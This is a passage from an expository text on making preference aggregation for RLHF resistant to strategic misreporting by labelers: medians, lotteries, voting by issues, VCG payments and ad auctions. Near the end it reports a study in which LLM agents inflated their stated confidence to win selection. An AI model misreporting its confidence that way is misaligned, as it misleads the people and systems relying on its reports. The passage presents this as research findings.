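where x_1 to x_n are the reports and a_1 to a_(n−1) are fixed ballots that the designer chooses in advance. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that this holds for any set of at least two levels on a line, so it covers a menu with a few settings as well as a continuous scale. If the rule need not be efficient, the designer can use n + 1 fixed ballots.

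With five people, the designer has four ballots to place.

| Fixed ballots | Result for ideals 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | The ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | The lowest report wins |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | The level stays at 3 unless everyone wants to move it the same way |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | Large minorities can pull the result towards them |

A company could use the third row to protect a tested default. The last row helps when opinion is polarised. If three people want 0 and two want 10, the ordinary median is 0, but with the evenly spread ballots it is 4, the same as the mean. According to *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021), the rule in the last row is the only continuous strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and always divides the scale in proportion to the sizes of the two camps.

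The choice between the first and last rows depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance. If it grows linearly, at the same rate for everyone, the ordinary median maximizes social welfare, so requiring strategyproofness doesn't reduce welfare. If it grows with the square of the distance, and ideals are equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* finds that the evenly spread ballots do best on average among strategyproof rules.

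### Several scales at once

An assistant's manner varies on more than one scale, a case Moulin left open. Border and Jordan solved a large part of it in 1983 by showing that a designer can take a median, with or without fixed ballots, on each scale separately. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, extend their result. The result requires that people prefer an outcome that moves closer to their ideal on some scales and no further away on the others, and that every combination of levels be possible. The possible outcomes then form a box, or a rectangle if there are two scales.

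Taking a separate median on each scale does not stop groups from gaining by misreporting together, however. Suppose three people have ideals of (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10) on scales for humour, detail and warmth. The median on each scale is 0, so the assistant has none of these qualities even though each person wants one. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) uses this pattern to show that separate medians can give an unwelcome result. If people judge outcomes by straight-line distance, (0, 0, 0) is 10 points from everyone's ideal. The first two people can agree to report (5, 5, 0), which becomes the result. It is 7.1 points from each of their ideals and 12.2 points from the third person's.

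Taking a separate median on each scale also fails when the choice on one scale limits the choices on the others. Suppose three hospital departments have to divide a fixed amount of extra training among diagnosis, billing and patient letters.

| | Diagnosis | Billing | Letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Department 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Department 3 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 100% |
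| **Medians** | 30% | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The medians leave 30% of the training unassigned. Scaling them up to 100% gives 43%, 29% and 29%, but lets department 1 gain by exaggerating. If department 1 reports 80%, 10% and 10%, the medians become 30%, 10% and 10%, which scale up to 60%, 20% and 20%, the split it wanted. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) identifies the fixed total as the reason the usual method of taking a median for each item doesn't work.

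A cap is easier to handle than a fixed total. Suppose an answer of at most 300 words has to fit an explanation, examples and warnings, and 100 people each propose a length for all three parts that respects the limit. The designer can give each part the largest number of words that at least Q people asked for. Barberà and colleagues show that with m parts and n people the result always respects the cap if

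m × Q > (m − 1) × n

Here Q has to be at least 67. For each part, at most 33 of the 100 people asked for less than the chosen length, so at most 99 asked for less on at least one part. That leaves at least one person who asked for the chosen length or more on all three parts. That person's proposal fits the limit, so the chosen lengths do too. The drawback is that 34 people can keep any part short. With ten parts, Q rises to 91, and ten people can do it.

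Which rules are strategyproof depends on the shape of the set of possible outcomes. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, study outcomes on a closed curved surface without flat parts, such as a sphere, where each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the coordinates. They prove that any strategyproof rule that respects unanimous reports and doesn't use chance must always choose the same person's best point. If the points inside the surface are also possible, averaging everyone's best points is strategyproof. Averaging fails on the bluntness scale because people can report a level beyond their ideal. On the sphere, each person's best point is already the furthest possible outcome in the direction they favour, so they can't exaggerate.

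### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Labelers usually compare answers instead of reporting an ideal point. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to these comparisons with an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. As in the earlier examples, a labeler's satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the set of weights fitted to one labeler's choices. The algorithm has four steps.

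1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's own comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate, containing the weights that remain plausible given the labeler's choices. The region shrinks as the labeler supplies more comparisons.
3. Take one set of plausible weights from every labeler and find the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible selection gives a set of plausible medians.
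4. Score each candidate model by its worst result under any of these medians, and choose the model with the best worst result.

Suppose a model's warmth can be set anywhere from −1 (cold) to 1 (warm), and three labelers have weights of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for it. If each estimate could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the median could lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Every value in that range favors warmth, so the algorithm sets it to 1. If each estimate could be off by 0.4, the median could lie between −0.1 and 0.7. Both a warm and a cold model could then score below zero, so the algorithm chooses 0 to avoid that risk.

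When the estimates are exact, only the sign of each median matters. The model takes a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The labeler with weight 0.8 gains nothing by claiming 8. Ten people with a weight of 0 for rhyme would outvote the labeler who once ruined the result by pretending to love it.

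Uncertain estimates bring back a small reason to exaggerate. With a margin of 0.4, the middle labeler can claim a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The lowest plausible median rises from −0.1 to 0.2, the algorithm sets warmth to 1 instead of 0, and the labeler gains 0.3. With a margin of 0.1, the same lie changes nothing. The algorithm is therefore only approximately strategyproof, and more data brings it closer to being fully strategyproof.

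### What the algorithm guarantees

Let k be the number of labelers, n the number of comparisons from each, and d the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the designer picks, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labeler i's gain from lying is at most

c × κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here c is an unspecified constant, and κ_i measures how poorly labeler i's comparisons cover the range of possible models. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per person halves the limit. Because c is unknown, the formula shows how fast the gain shrinks but not how large it is in a given system.

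The coverage term κ_i is large if some feature hardly varies in the comparisons. If a labeler only ever sees pairs of equally warm answers, their choices can't be used to estimate how much they value warmth, and the confidence region becomes very wide in that direction. The designer can prevent this by choosing pairs that differ on every feature. Labelers cannot make their own coverage worse, because it depends on the answers they see, not the ones they choose.

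The other guarantee concerns the loss of social welfare compared with the best possible model. If everyone is honest, the loss is at most

c × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model. The left-hand term shrinks as the number of labelers grows, because the median of many people's weights is supposed to approach their mean. The right-hand term grows with k, so each person has to supply more comparisons as more people join. Ignoring the logarithms, halving both terms takes 4 times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many in total. With paid labelers this quickly becomes unaffordable.

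These guarantees avoid the earlier 1/k limit on the social welfare of strategyproof methods because they assume more about the problem. One assumption is that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, so a labeler who likes warmth always wants more of it. This assumption doesn't fit someone whose ideal bluntness is 5. Adding the square of bluntness as a feature would describe that person, but bluntness and its square cannot vary independently, as the next assumption requires.

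That assumption is that the achievable feature levels form a box. The example behind the 1/k limit breaks it, because there the chances of the different answers have to add up to 100%. So does the earlier choice between answer a, with thoroughness 1/2 and friendliness 1/2, and answer b, with 3/4 and 0. Suppose three labelers have these weights:

| | Thoroughness | Friendliness | Real value of a | Real value of b |
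|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| **Median weights** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the medians select a. If labeler 1 claims weights of (1, −1), the median for friendliness falls to 0, b beats a by 0.375 to 0.25, and labeler 1 gains 0.05. The real total falls from 1.7 to 1.5. If the model could also give an answer with thoroughness 3/4 and friendliness 1/2, the medians of honest reports would select it, and labeler 1 would prefer it to both a and b.

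A designer can test whether the achievable models form a box by trying to produce one at every corner, such as a model that is both as thorough and as friendly as possible. With ten features there are 1,024 corners, and some are probably impossible, since a model can hardly be both extremely brief and extremely detailed. The algorithm therefore suits a few independent style settings better than a language model's whole behaviour.

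### What a median ignores

A median depends on how many people are on each side, not on how much they care. Suppose 60% of the admissions chatbot's students slightly prefer that it leave out the Pell Grant (a weight of 1 for leaving it out), while 40% badly need to hear about it (a weight of −4). The median weight is 1, so the chatbot leaves it out as often as it can. The mean weight is −1, so average satisfaction would be higher if the chatbot always mentioned the grant.

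Adding more labelers doesn't fix this, because the median stays at 1 and the mean at −1. When opinion is lopsided, the proof of the welfare guarantee fails at the step that brings the median close to the mean. The guarantee should be trusted only if the median weight for each feature is close to the mean weight. The limit on the gain from lying doesn't depend on this step, so it still holds. On a single scale, adding evenly spread fixed ballots gives a large minority more say, but this method also counts people without measuring how strongly they feel.

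Medians can also waste expertise. Suppose three labelers report whether a road is congested. One is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%, with independent errors. The median of yes-or-no reports is the majority answer, which here is right only 82% of the time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* proves that a median keeps losing accuracy in this way round after round, even if everyone is honest, because it cannot give the most accurate person full weight. Its alternative adjusts each person's weight once the truth is known, so it can be used for traffic reports but not for matters of taste.

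### Checking for single peaks

A designer can test whether preferences are single-peaked before relying on a median. The simplest way is a pilot in which people rank sample answers at, say, five levels of bluntness. The rankings shouldn't affect the assistant's behavior, and participants should know this, so they have no reason to misreport their preferences.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives two signs that a scale from gentle to blunt isn't working. One is a valley, where someone ranks a level below both a gentler one and a blunter one. The other is several people ranking the middle answer last, because only the gentlest or the bluntest answer can come last if the scale works. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings of five levels have no valley, so about 13% of random rankings would pass. A pass rate above 90% would therefore be strong evidence that the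 scale works. Some failures will be slips, which the designer can separate from real valleys by repeating the exercise with different prompts.

The designer should fix the order of the levels before collecting any votes that count. If the system works out the order from those votes, a false ranking can change the order, and the proof that nobody gains by lying no longer applies.

With several scales, the pilot also has to test whether a person's ideal on one scale depends on where another is set. One way is to ask people how blunt they want a one-line answer to be, and then a full-page one. Someone who wants 8 for short answers and 3 for long ones has no single honest number to report for bluntness, and their best report depends on how long they expect the answers to be.

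## Voting question by question and drawing a labeler at random

A median requires answers that can be ordered on a scale, and in many choices they can't be. Suppose ten labelers disagree about whether a chatbot's first reply to someone whose father has just died should offer condolences, ask a question or give practical advice. A random dictatorship draws one of the ten by lottery and follows that person's report.

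If the draw picks a particular labeler, that labeler's report decides the answer, so they do best by naming their real favourite. If it picks someone else, their report has no effect. Write λ_i for labeler i's chance in the draw. Then i's average satisfaction is

λ_i × u_i(the answer i names) + sum over every other labeler j of λ_j × u_i(the answer j names)

Labeler i controls only the first term, which is largest when i reports honestly. This holds for any number of answers, and i doesn't need to know λ_i. But the designer must fix each labeler's chance of being drawn before anyone reports. If labelers who often agreed with the majority were more likely to be drawn, labelers would have a reason to copy the majority.

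The developer can draw a labeler at random for each question instead of drawing one labeler to decide them all. With 40 labelers and a million questions, each labeler decides about 25,000. If satisfaction adds up across questions, every labeler's expected satisfaction is the same under both methods. A single draw is riskier because it could let the most eccentric labeler decide every question.

### What a model does for each person

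Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model can replace the lottery. They assume, as in the earlier example with two labelers, that a person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Each question offers two answers, and they measure satisfaction relative to a coin toss between the two.

Suppose users ask two questions equally often. On question 1, the first answer is 2 points more thorough than the second but 1 point less friendly. On question 2, the first answer is 1 point more thorough and 1 point friendlier. Labeler 1 cares only about thoroughness and labeler 2 only about friendliness, each with a weight of 1.

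A model's impact on a feature is an average over the questions. Each question contributes the first answer's lead on that feature, multiplied by the difference between the model's chance of giving that answer and one half. A person's satisfaction is the model's impact on each feature times the person's weight for that feature, summed over the features.

| Model | Chance of first answer (question 1, question 2) | Impact (thoroughness, friendliness) | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Total |
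|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's ideal | 100%, 100% | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2's ideal | 0%, 100% | (−1/4, 1/2) | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Lottery | 50%, 100% | (1/4, 1/4) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The lottery's impact is the average of the two ideals. Under these assumptions, people's satisfaction with a model depends only on its impact, even if the model has billions of parameters.

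A system that added up the labelers' weights would choose labeler 1's ideal, which has the highest total. Labeler 2 could then claim a weight of 3 for friendliness, which would switch the system to labeler 2's ideal and cut the true total from 3/4 to 1/4. This claim would change nothing under the lottery, because labeler 2 still prefers the same answer to each question.

### Voting by issues

The lottery belongs to a larger family of rules called voting by issues. Each person votes for one of the two answers to each question, and the rule uses the votes to set each answer's chance of being chosen. An extra vote for an answer must never lower its chance, and an answer that everyone votes for must be chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof.

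The proof takes one question at a time. A person gains when their preferred answer becomes more likely, and voting for the other answer can never make it more likely. Their vote on one question doesn't affect the other questions, so voting honestly on all of them gives them the best total result.

Majority voting meets both conditions, and so does a rule that keeps a default answer unless 90% vote against it. The designer can use different rules for different questions, provided the choice of rule doesn't depend on the votes.

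Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that all strategyproof rules work like menus. The other people's reports determine which outcomes are on a person's menu, and the rule picks that person's favourite from it. If six of the other nine labelers vote for condolences over advice, the tenth labeler's menu under the lottery is a 60% or a 70% chance of condolences. Under majority voting, the menu contains only condolences, because the tenth vote can't change the result.

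### Building the lottery into one model

A model that varies its answers can have the same effect as the lottery without storing anyone's preferences separately. Suppose a single model in the example has weights of 2 for thoroughness and 4 for friendliness. On question 1 the first answer's lead is 2 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 0 points, so the model gives each answer half the time. On question 2 the lead is 6 points, so it gives the first answer 99.8% of the time. The developer can bring that percentage as close to 100% as they like by scaling up both weights by the same factor.

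Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match any lottery among labelers on each person's average satisfaction, either exactly or, as here, as closely as desired. The model may not match the lottery on every question. With three questions and only two features, one set of weights may be unable to reproduce all three vote shares.

Ordinary RLHF finds this model if the labels are votes. As in the Borda proof, the fit settles where no small change helps, which here means that

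average of (share of labelers choosing the first answer − model's chance of giving it) × (first answer's lead on a feature) = 0

for every feature. The model then has the same impact as a system that answers each question as a randomly drawn labeler would. No one can gain by lying to that system, so no one can gain by lying to this form of RLHF either.

### Why other papers find that labelers can game RLHF

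This seems to contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues, who find that labelers have reason to misreport, and Kleine Buening and colleagues, who show that misreporting can do great damage. The papers differ in three assumptions.

The lottery result assumes that honest labelers always pick the answer they prefer, however slightly, so they can only lie by switching sides. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that honest labelers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so their labels also carry information about how strong their preferences are. A labeler who scores A 0.4 points above B would then pick A in about 60% of similar comparisons. If this person is one of ten labelers, always picking A raises the model's chance of giving A by about 4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under this assumption people always gain by overstating their preferences. The gain is tiny if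 preferences are strong, since an honest labeler who scores A 5 points above B already picks A 99.3% of the time.

A developer can deal with this by telling labelers to always pick the answer they like better. Doing so is then no longer an exaggeration, but the labels don't show how much each labeler cares.

The papers also differ on whether the model varies its answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume votes without noise, but their model always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. In the earlier example, three of five voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. The model answers B, and a supporter of A can gain by falsely ranking C above B. If the model instead faces the same pairs in use as in training and gives each answer with probability proportional to its support, it works like the earlier lottery based on Borda scores, and the same lie can only hurt that supporter.

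Real training often ends up closer to always giving the most popular answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of labelers prefer an answer, a model trained only to maximise the reward gives it every time. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this but carries over that model's biases. If labelers split 60–40 and the starting model already gave the majority's answer 80% of the time, the trained model gives it 86% of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, set so that the ideal result matches the labelers' split. In tests on two models, this reduced the gap between the models' answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

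The lottery result holds only if labelers vote on the same questions that users ask. Suppose ten labelers vote on two training questions, one where the answers differ only in thoroughness and one where they differ only in friendliness, and eight favour the better answer on each. But users only ask questions where one answer is a point more thorough and the other a point friendlier. The fitted model gives each answer half the time. If a labeler who likes both qualities, but thoroughness more, falsely votes against friendliness, the model gives the thorough answer 63% of the time. The lie doesn't hurt the labeler, because users never ask the question the labeler lied about.

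Open-ended chat also breaks this condition, because labelers compare two answers while the model chooses among many. If the model in the five-voter example chooses among all three answers, with probabilities set by the fitted scores, the lie raises A's chance from 38% to 41%, lowers B's from 51% to 41% and raises C's from 11% to 18%. If the liar values C at zero, they gain when they value B at less than about a third of A.

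Labelers must not be able to choose their questions either. Users who rate only answers on a favourite subject gain extra weight there, even if every rating is honest.

### What the lottery costs

Suppose 99 people each gain 1 from answer a, and one person gains 1,000 from answer b. Drawing a labeler at random selects answer a 99% of the time and answer b 1% of the time, so the average total gain is 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 108. A majority vote always selects answer a, for a total of 99. Always selecting answer b would yield 1,000, and a coin toss between the two would yield about 550 on average.

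The lottery counts the person with 1,000 at stake as one vote. If it weighted votes by strength of preference, any of the other 99 could claim to have 1,000 at stake too. The example has the same pattern as the earlier worst case, in which a random dictatorship loses almost all of the possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss is small when people's weights are close to the average. They measured the loss on four sets of real choices, as a share of the best possible gain over a coin toss.

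| Dataset | People chose between | Gain lost by the lottery | Average split on a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 15.7% | 83–17 |
| Community Alignment | Two chatbot answers | 26.0% | 80–20 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 76–24 |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 71–29 |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly split. Wojtowicz and colleagues call it limited, which is fair compared with the worst case, but a designer may not want to give up a quarter or more of the possible gain. The figures measure the satisfaction of the people who made the choices, not of the patients or the hungry. They may also understate the loss, because the weights come from each person's own choices, and those may not show how much is at stake, as in the Pell Grant example.

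The assumption that satisfaction is a weighted sum matters less. Wojtowicz and colleagues added a squared term for each feature, which clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. Choosing as if satisfaction were a weighted sum lost at most 4% of welfare on any dataset. Their proofs also assume fixed features, which is a harder problem because training a language model usually changes its features as well as the weights on them.

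Community Alignment has 2,387 annotators, the most in these tests. Some of them would be worse off than with a coin toss, whether the developer used the lottery, ordinary RLHF or the model with the highest total welfare. Under the lottery, someone who sides with a 20% minority on every question gets their preferred answer 20% of the time, while a coin toss would give it to them half the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by setting a minimum level of satisfaction for everyone and choosing the model with the highest total satisfaction that meets it. Average welfare falls as the minimum rises. Most of the loss comes from protecting a few people, and almost everyone else would be better off without those people's data. A minimum also gives people a reason to exaggerate. The strictest version makes the worst-off person as satisfied as possible, as MaxMin-RLHF does, and one labeler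 gamed that method in the earlier example.

### Answers in proportion to population shares

With more than two answers, random dictatorship requires everyone's first choice, which pooled pairwise comparisons may not reveal. If one person ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, every comparison is a 1–1 tie. The same happens if they rank B, A, C and C, A, B. Random dictatorship should choose A half the time in the first case and never in the second, but the pooled data are identical.

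In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues look for a rule that comes close using only pairwise data. They propose two axioms. Under population-proportional alignment, an answer's chance must be at least some fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. Under population-bounded manipulability, people who share a favourite can't raise its chance by lying above

γ_1 × (their share of the population) + γ_2, where γ_1 is positive and γ_1 + γ_2 = 1

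Random dictatorship meets both perfectly, because a group with a 30% share gets its favourite 30% of the time whatever it reports. RLHF that always gives the top answer fails both, because a group whose share rises from 49% to 51% goes from never getting its favourite to always getting it.

Their rule finds each answer's smallest share of support against any rival, which is the largest share of people who could rank it first. It then picks an answer at random, with chances proportional to these shares. For the five voters, A's smallest share is 60%, B's is 40% and C's is 0%, so the chances are 60%, 40% and 0%, as in a random dictatorship. With many answers, the rule can match a random dictatorship poorly. Kim and colleagues show that no rule using only pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of answers.

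The rule is not strategyproof. Suppose 40% of people rank A, B, C, 30% rank B, A, C and 30% rank C, A, B. Honest reports give A a 54% chance and the others 23% each. If B's supporters bury A by reporting B, C, A, B's chance rises to 30%. They gain from this if they value A less than half as much as B and value C at zero. No other report would raise B's chance above 30%. The general limit, with γ_1 and γ_2 both 1/2, is looser, at 65% for a group of this size.

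Unlike strategyproofness, which concerns one person at a time, these axioms limit what a whole group can gain. Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, a group that lied raised its favourite's chance of being chosen by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and by 1.2 under Nash learning, which trains a model so that no rival model's answers would win more than half the comparisons against its own. The average gain was 0.09 points under a version of their rule that leans slightly towards popular answers.

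Protecting small groups made the recommendations less popular. Viewers preferred the film RLHF chose to a random one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the film the fully proportional rule chose. When Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to answer questions about favourite colours, the least well represented group still got only 9% of its proportional share, and practically nothing under direct preference optimisation.

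### Would users accept an answer chosen by lottery?

A lottery is a poor choice for questions of fact. If 5% of labelers believe a myth about vaccines, the model repeats it in about 5% of its answers on the subject. A lottery is worse for dangerous requests, because users can ask again. If 2% of labelers would approve of instructions for making a weapon, someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting them at least once.

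Voting by issues can avoid this problem because the designer can choose a different rule for dangerous questions, such as refusing unless 95% of labelers vote to help. This rule is still strategyproof, but the designer has to recognise the dangerous questions in advance.

People may also object if two users ask the same question and get opposite answers, especially when the answer decides who gets a kidney. The developer could draw one labeler per question and keep that choice, so that asking again doesn't change the answer. Labelers would have no reason to lie even if they found out which questions they decide, though others would then know whom to bribe. Users might still get a new draw by rewording the question.

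A lottery suits matters of taste better. Halpern and colleagues note that varied answers are useful in creative work, where trained models tend to repeat a few high-scoring responses. They also describe alternatives for questions on which people disagree, such as showing several answers side by side or writing a statement that most people can support. These avoid leaving the answer to chance, but the proof that people do best by answering honestly does not cover them. For example, if a list has room for only three answers, people whose favourite is sure of a place can gain by backing their second choice.

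Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate how satisfied people would be with the answers, but not how they would feel about the random draw. Someone who asks for advice about a custody dispute may accept that sensible people disagree and still resent being given one randomly chosen person's view without being told. The answer could include how the labelers were split, which would also let the person ask for the other side.

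## Charging for influence and paying for honest labels

A lottery among labelers has to ignore how strongly people feel, because exaggerating is free. If exaggerating costs money, a rule can take strength of preference into account. The best-known way to do this is the VCG payment, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. It is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

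Suppose three groups share a model, and the developer picks the style with the highest total reported value.

| | Style X | Style Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 6 | 5 |

If everyone reports honestly, X wins. Without group 1, Y would have won and given the other two groups a total of 5, so group 1 pays 5 and is still 1 better off. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing, because neither changed the result.

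If group 2 claims that Y is worth 10 to it, Y wins by 11 to 6. Without group 2, X would have won and given the other two groups 6 instead of 1. Group 2 therefore pays 5 for something worth 4 to it.

The same reasoning works for any number of groups and outcomes. Group i pays

(the others' total if i had not taken part) − (the others' total under the actual outcome)

Agent i's net benefit is its real value for the chosen outcome, plus the value the others report for that outcome, minus an amount that i's report cannot affect. If i reports honestly, the rule picks the outcome that maximizes the sum of the first two parts, so no false report gives i a higher net benefit.

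These payments deter a group from lying alone, but not groups that lie together. If groups 2 and 3 both report 10, Y wins by 20 to 6. Y would still win if either group were absent, so neither pays anything. Group 2 gains 4, group 3 gains 1, and group 1 loses the style it valued most. Group 2 could do the same on its own by registering twice. A provider therefore has to forbid such deals by contract and look for groups whose reported values jump at the same time.

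### Charging groups that share a fine-tuned model

Sun and colleagues adapt VCG payments to the fine-tuning service described earlier, in which each group submits a reward model and its number of members. They first show that honesty is rarely the best choice if the provider charges nothing. A group that likes some answers more than others, but scores even its least favourite above zero, always gains by lowering that score, whatever the others report. If the lowest score is already zero, the group can usually gain by slightly changing another one. Only a group that values all answers equally is sure to have no reason to lie.

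The payment formula has to include the training penalty for drifting from the initial model:

payment of group i = (others' satisfaction − penalty) for the model trained without i − (others' satisfaction − penalty) for the model trained with everyone

Suppose a department of three people wants formal answers and a department of seven wants casual ones. Each person gets 1 from an answer in their preferred style and 0 from the other. The initial model uses each style half the time, and the penalty is 10 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The small department then has these options:

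| Small department's choice | Formal answers | Real satisfaction | Payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take no part | 33% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Report 3 members | 40% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Claim 7 members | 50% | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Sun and colleagues prove that a group does best by reporting both its scores and its size honestly. The proof assumes the objective is a sum, so it does not cover MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes only for the least satisfied group.

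The provider has little choice about what to charge. With the usual penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty best differs from the formula only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. A provider that never wants to pay groups cannot charge less than the formula. If it also promises that no honest group will have a negative net benefit, in some situations it can charge only slightly more.

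In practice the provider measures satisfaction by sampling answers, which introduces errors. If no score is off by more than ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its scores. With scores between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.01, a group of 20 can gain at most 0.4 in total, or 0.02 per member.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. The formula needs one extra training run for each group, so ten groups need eleven runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

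- The provider can reuse the intermediate models saved during the main run and charge as if the one that suits the others best had been the alternative. This takes no extra training, but a group's report influences the saved models, so a lie might pay, although it would be hard to work out which one.
- The provider can train briefly without each group. The group's report cannot influence that run, so honesty remains best. But the half-trained model may serve the others worse than the final one, and then the formula tells the provider to pay the group.

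Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open model. In one setting, one simulated group wanted a harmless assistant and another wanted a humorous one. In the other, one group wanted faithful summaries of Reddit posts and another cared about their general quality. The groups had 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3 members. To reduce training, the researchers fine-tuned one model per preference, blended the two in various proportions and picked the best blend.

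In the experiments, a group could lie by inflating its size, or by exaggerating its own scores and subtracting some of the other group's. Both lies gave the group a model it liked better, but in every setting the payment exceeded the gain from lying. That was nearly certain in advance, because the provider chose from a short list of blends and could find the exact best one. The more informative result is that such crude lies change a real model enough to be worth telling without the payment.

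### When training finds only an approximate best

VCG payments can fail to make honesty the best strategy if the developer doesn't find the best outcome. Suppose the developer starts from style Y and switches to X only if X leads by at least 2. In the example with three groups, X leads by 6 to 5, so the developer wrongly keeps Y. If group 1 claims that X is worth 7 to it, the developer switches. Group 1 then pays 5 for a style it values at 6, so it gains 1 by lying.

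Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject VCG for this reason, since nobody can compute the exact best language model. Their alternative, MOSAIC, is an auction in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply. A language model first writes a shortlist of candidate replies, and each advertiser reports what each candidate is worth to it. The system then draws one reply at random, with the chance of each proportional to

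(its probability under the ordinary chatbot ÷ its probability under the model that wrote the shortlist) × exp(total reported value ÷ τ)

where τ sets how strongly the system favours the ordinary chatbot's replies. For any given shortlist, these chances are the exact solution to a small version of the training problem, so payments can make honesty best however poor the shortlist is.

Suppose a reply that mentions a music school is worth 1 to the school and has a 20% chance of being chosen without a bid. With τ = 1, an honest bid raises the chance to 40% and costs 0.11 on average, for a net benefit of 0.30. If the school claims a value of 3, the chance rises to 83%, but the average charge is 0.93, so the school loses 0.10.

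Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 user questions with two advertisers each. A shortlist of 20 replies came close to their estimate of the ideal, using about as much computing as five ordinary queries. The model that wrote the shortlist needed a description of each advertiser, because an ordinary chatbot rarely mentions specific brands. Advertisers write these descriptions themselves, and the proof takes the resulting shortlist as given, so the researchers want the descriptions to be factual and easy to verify. MOSAIC chooses among replies only when users ask questions, so it can't replace a shared fine-tuned model that has to run without the bidders.

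### When language models do the bidding

Companies may let AI agents bid for them. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism fails for such agents because the same model may prefer X under one prompt and Y under another. In Guo's proof, an agent gains by bidding as if it had received a different prompt.

The proof depends on a payment formula with its two terms reversed. Under that formula, group 2 in the opening example would receive 5 for imposing a loss of 5 on the others, so it would gain by lying. With the usual formula, the lie in the proof never benefits the agent. An honest bid selects the outcome with the highest sum of the agent's current value and the others' reports, and the agent's net benefit depends on that sum. The agent's preferences under another prompt don't affect this.

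A model may still bid badly even though honesty is its best strategy. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the simplest VCG auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For items worth up to $49, the models underbid by $0.50 to $5.30 on average. When the price rose step by step and the models only had to decide when to drop out, the average shortfall was $1.20 or less. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and found that more capable ones already bid almost honestly.

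Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two models. One model always bid its exact value. The other did so only once, although its other bids were close. The bidder with the highest value won every auction.

Models also respond to bad incentives. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents reported how confident they were in their work, and the system selected the most confident. When their reward depended only on being selected, the agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, and 96% of those that could get selected by inflating it did so. Payment rules that removed the gain from inflating sharply reduced the distortion. VCG therefore looks workable for capable model bidders, but a company should first test its agent on auctions with known values.

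### Paying labelers when there is no right answer to check

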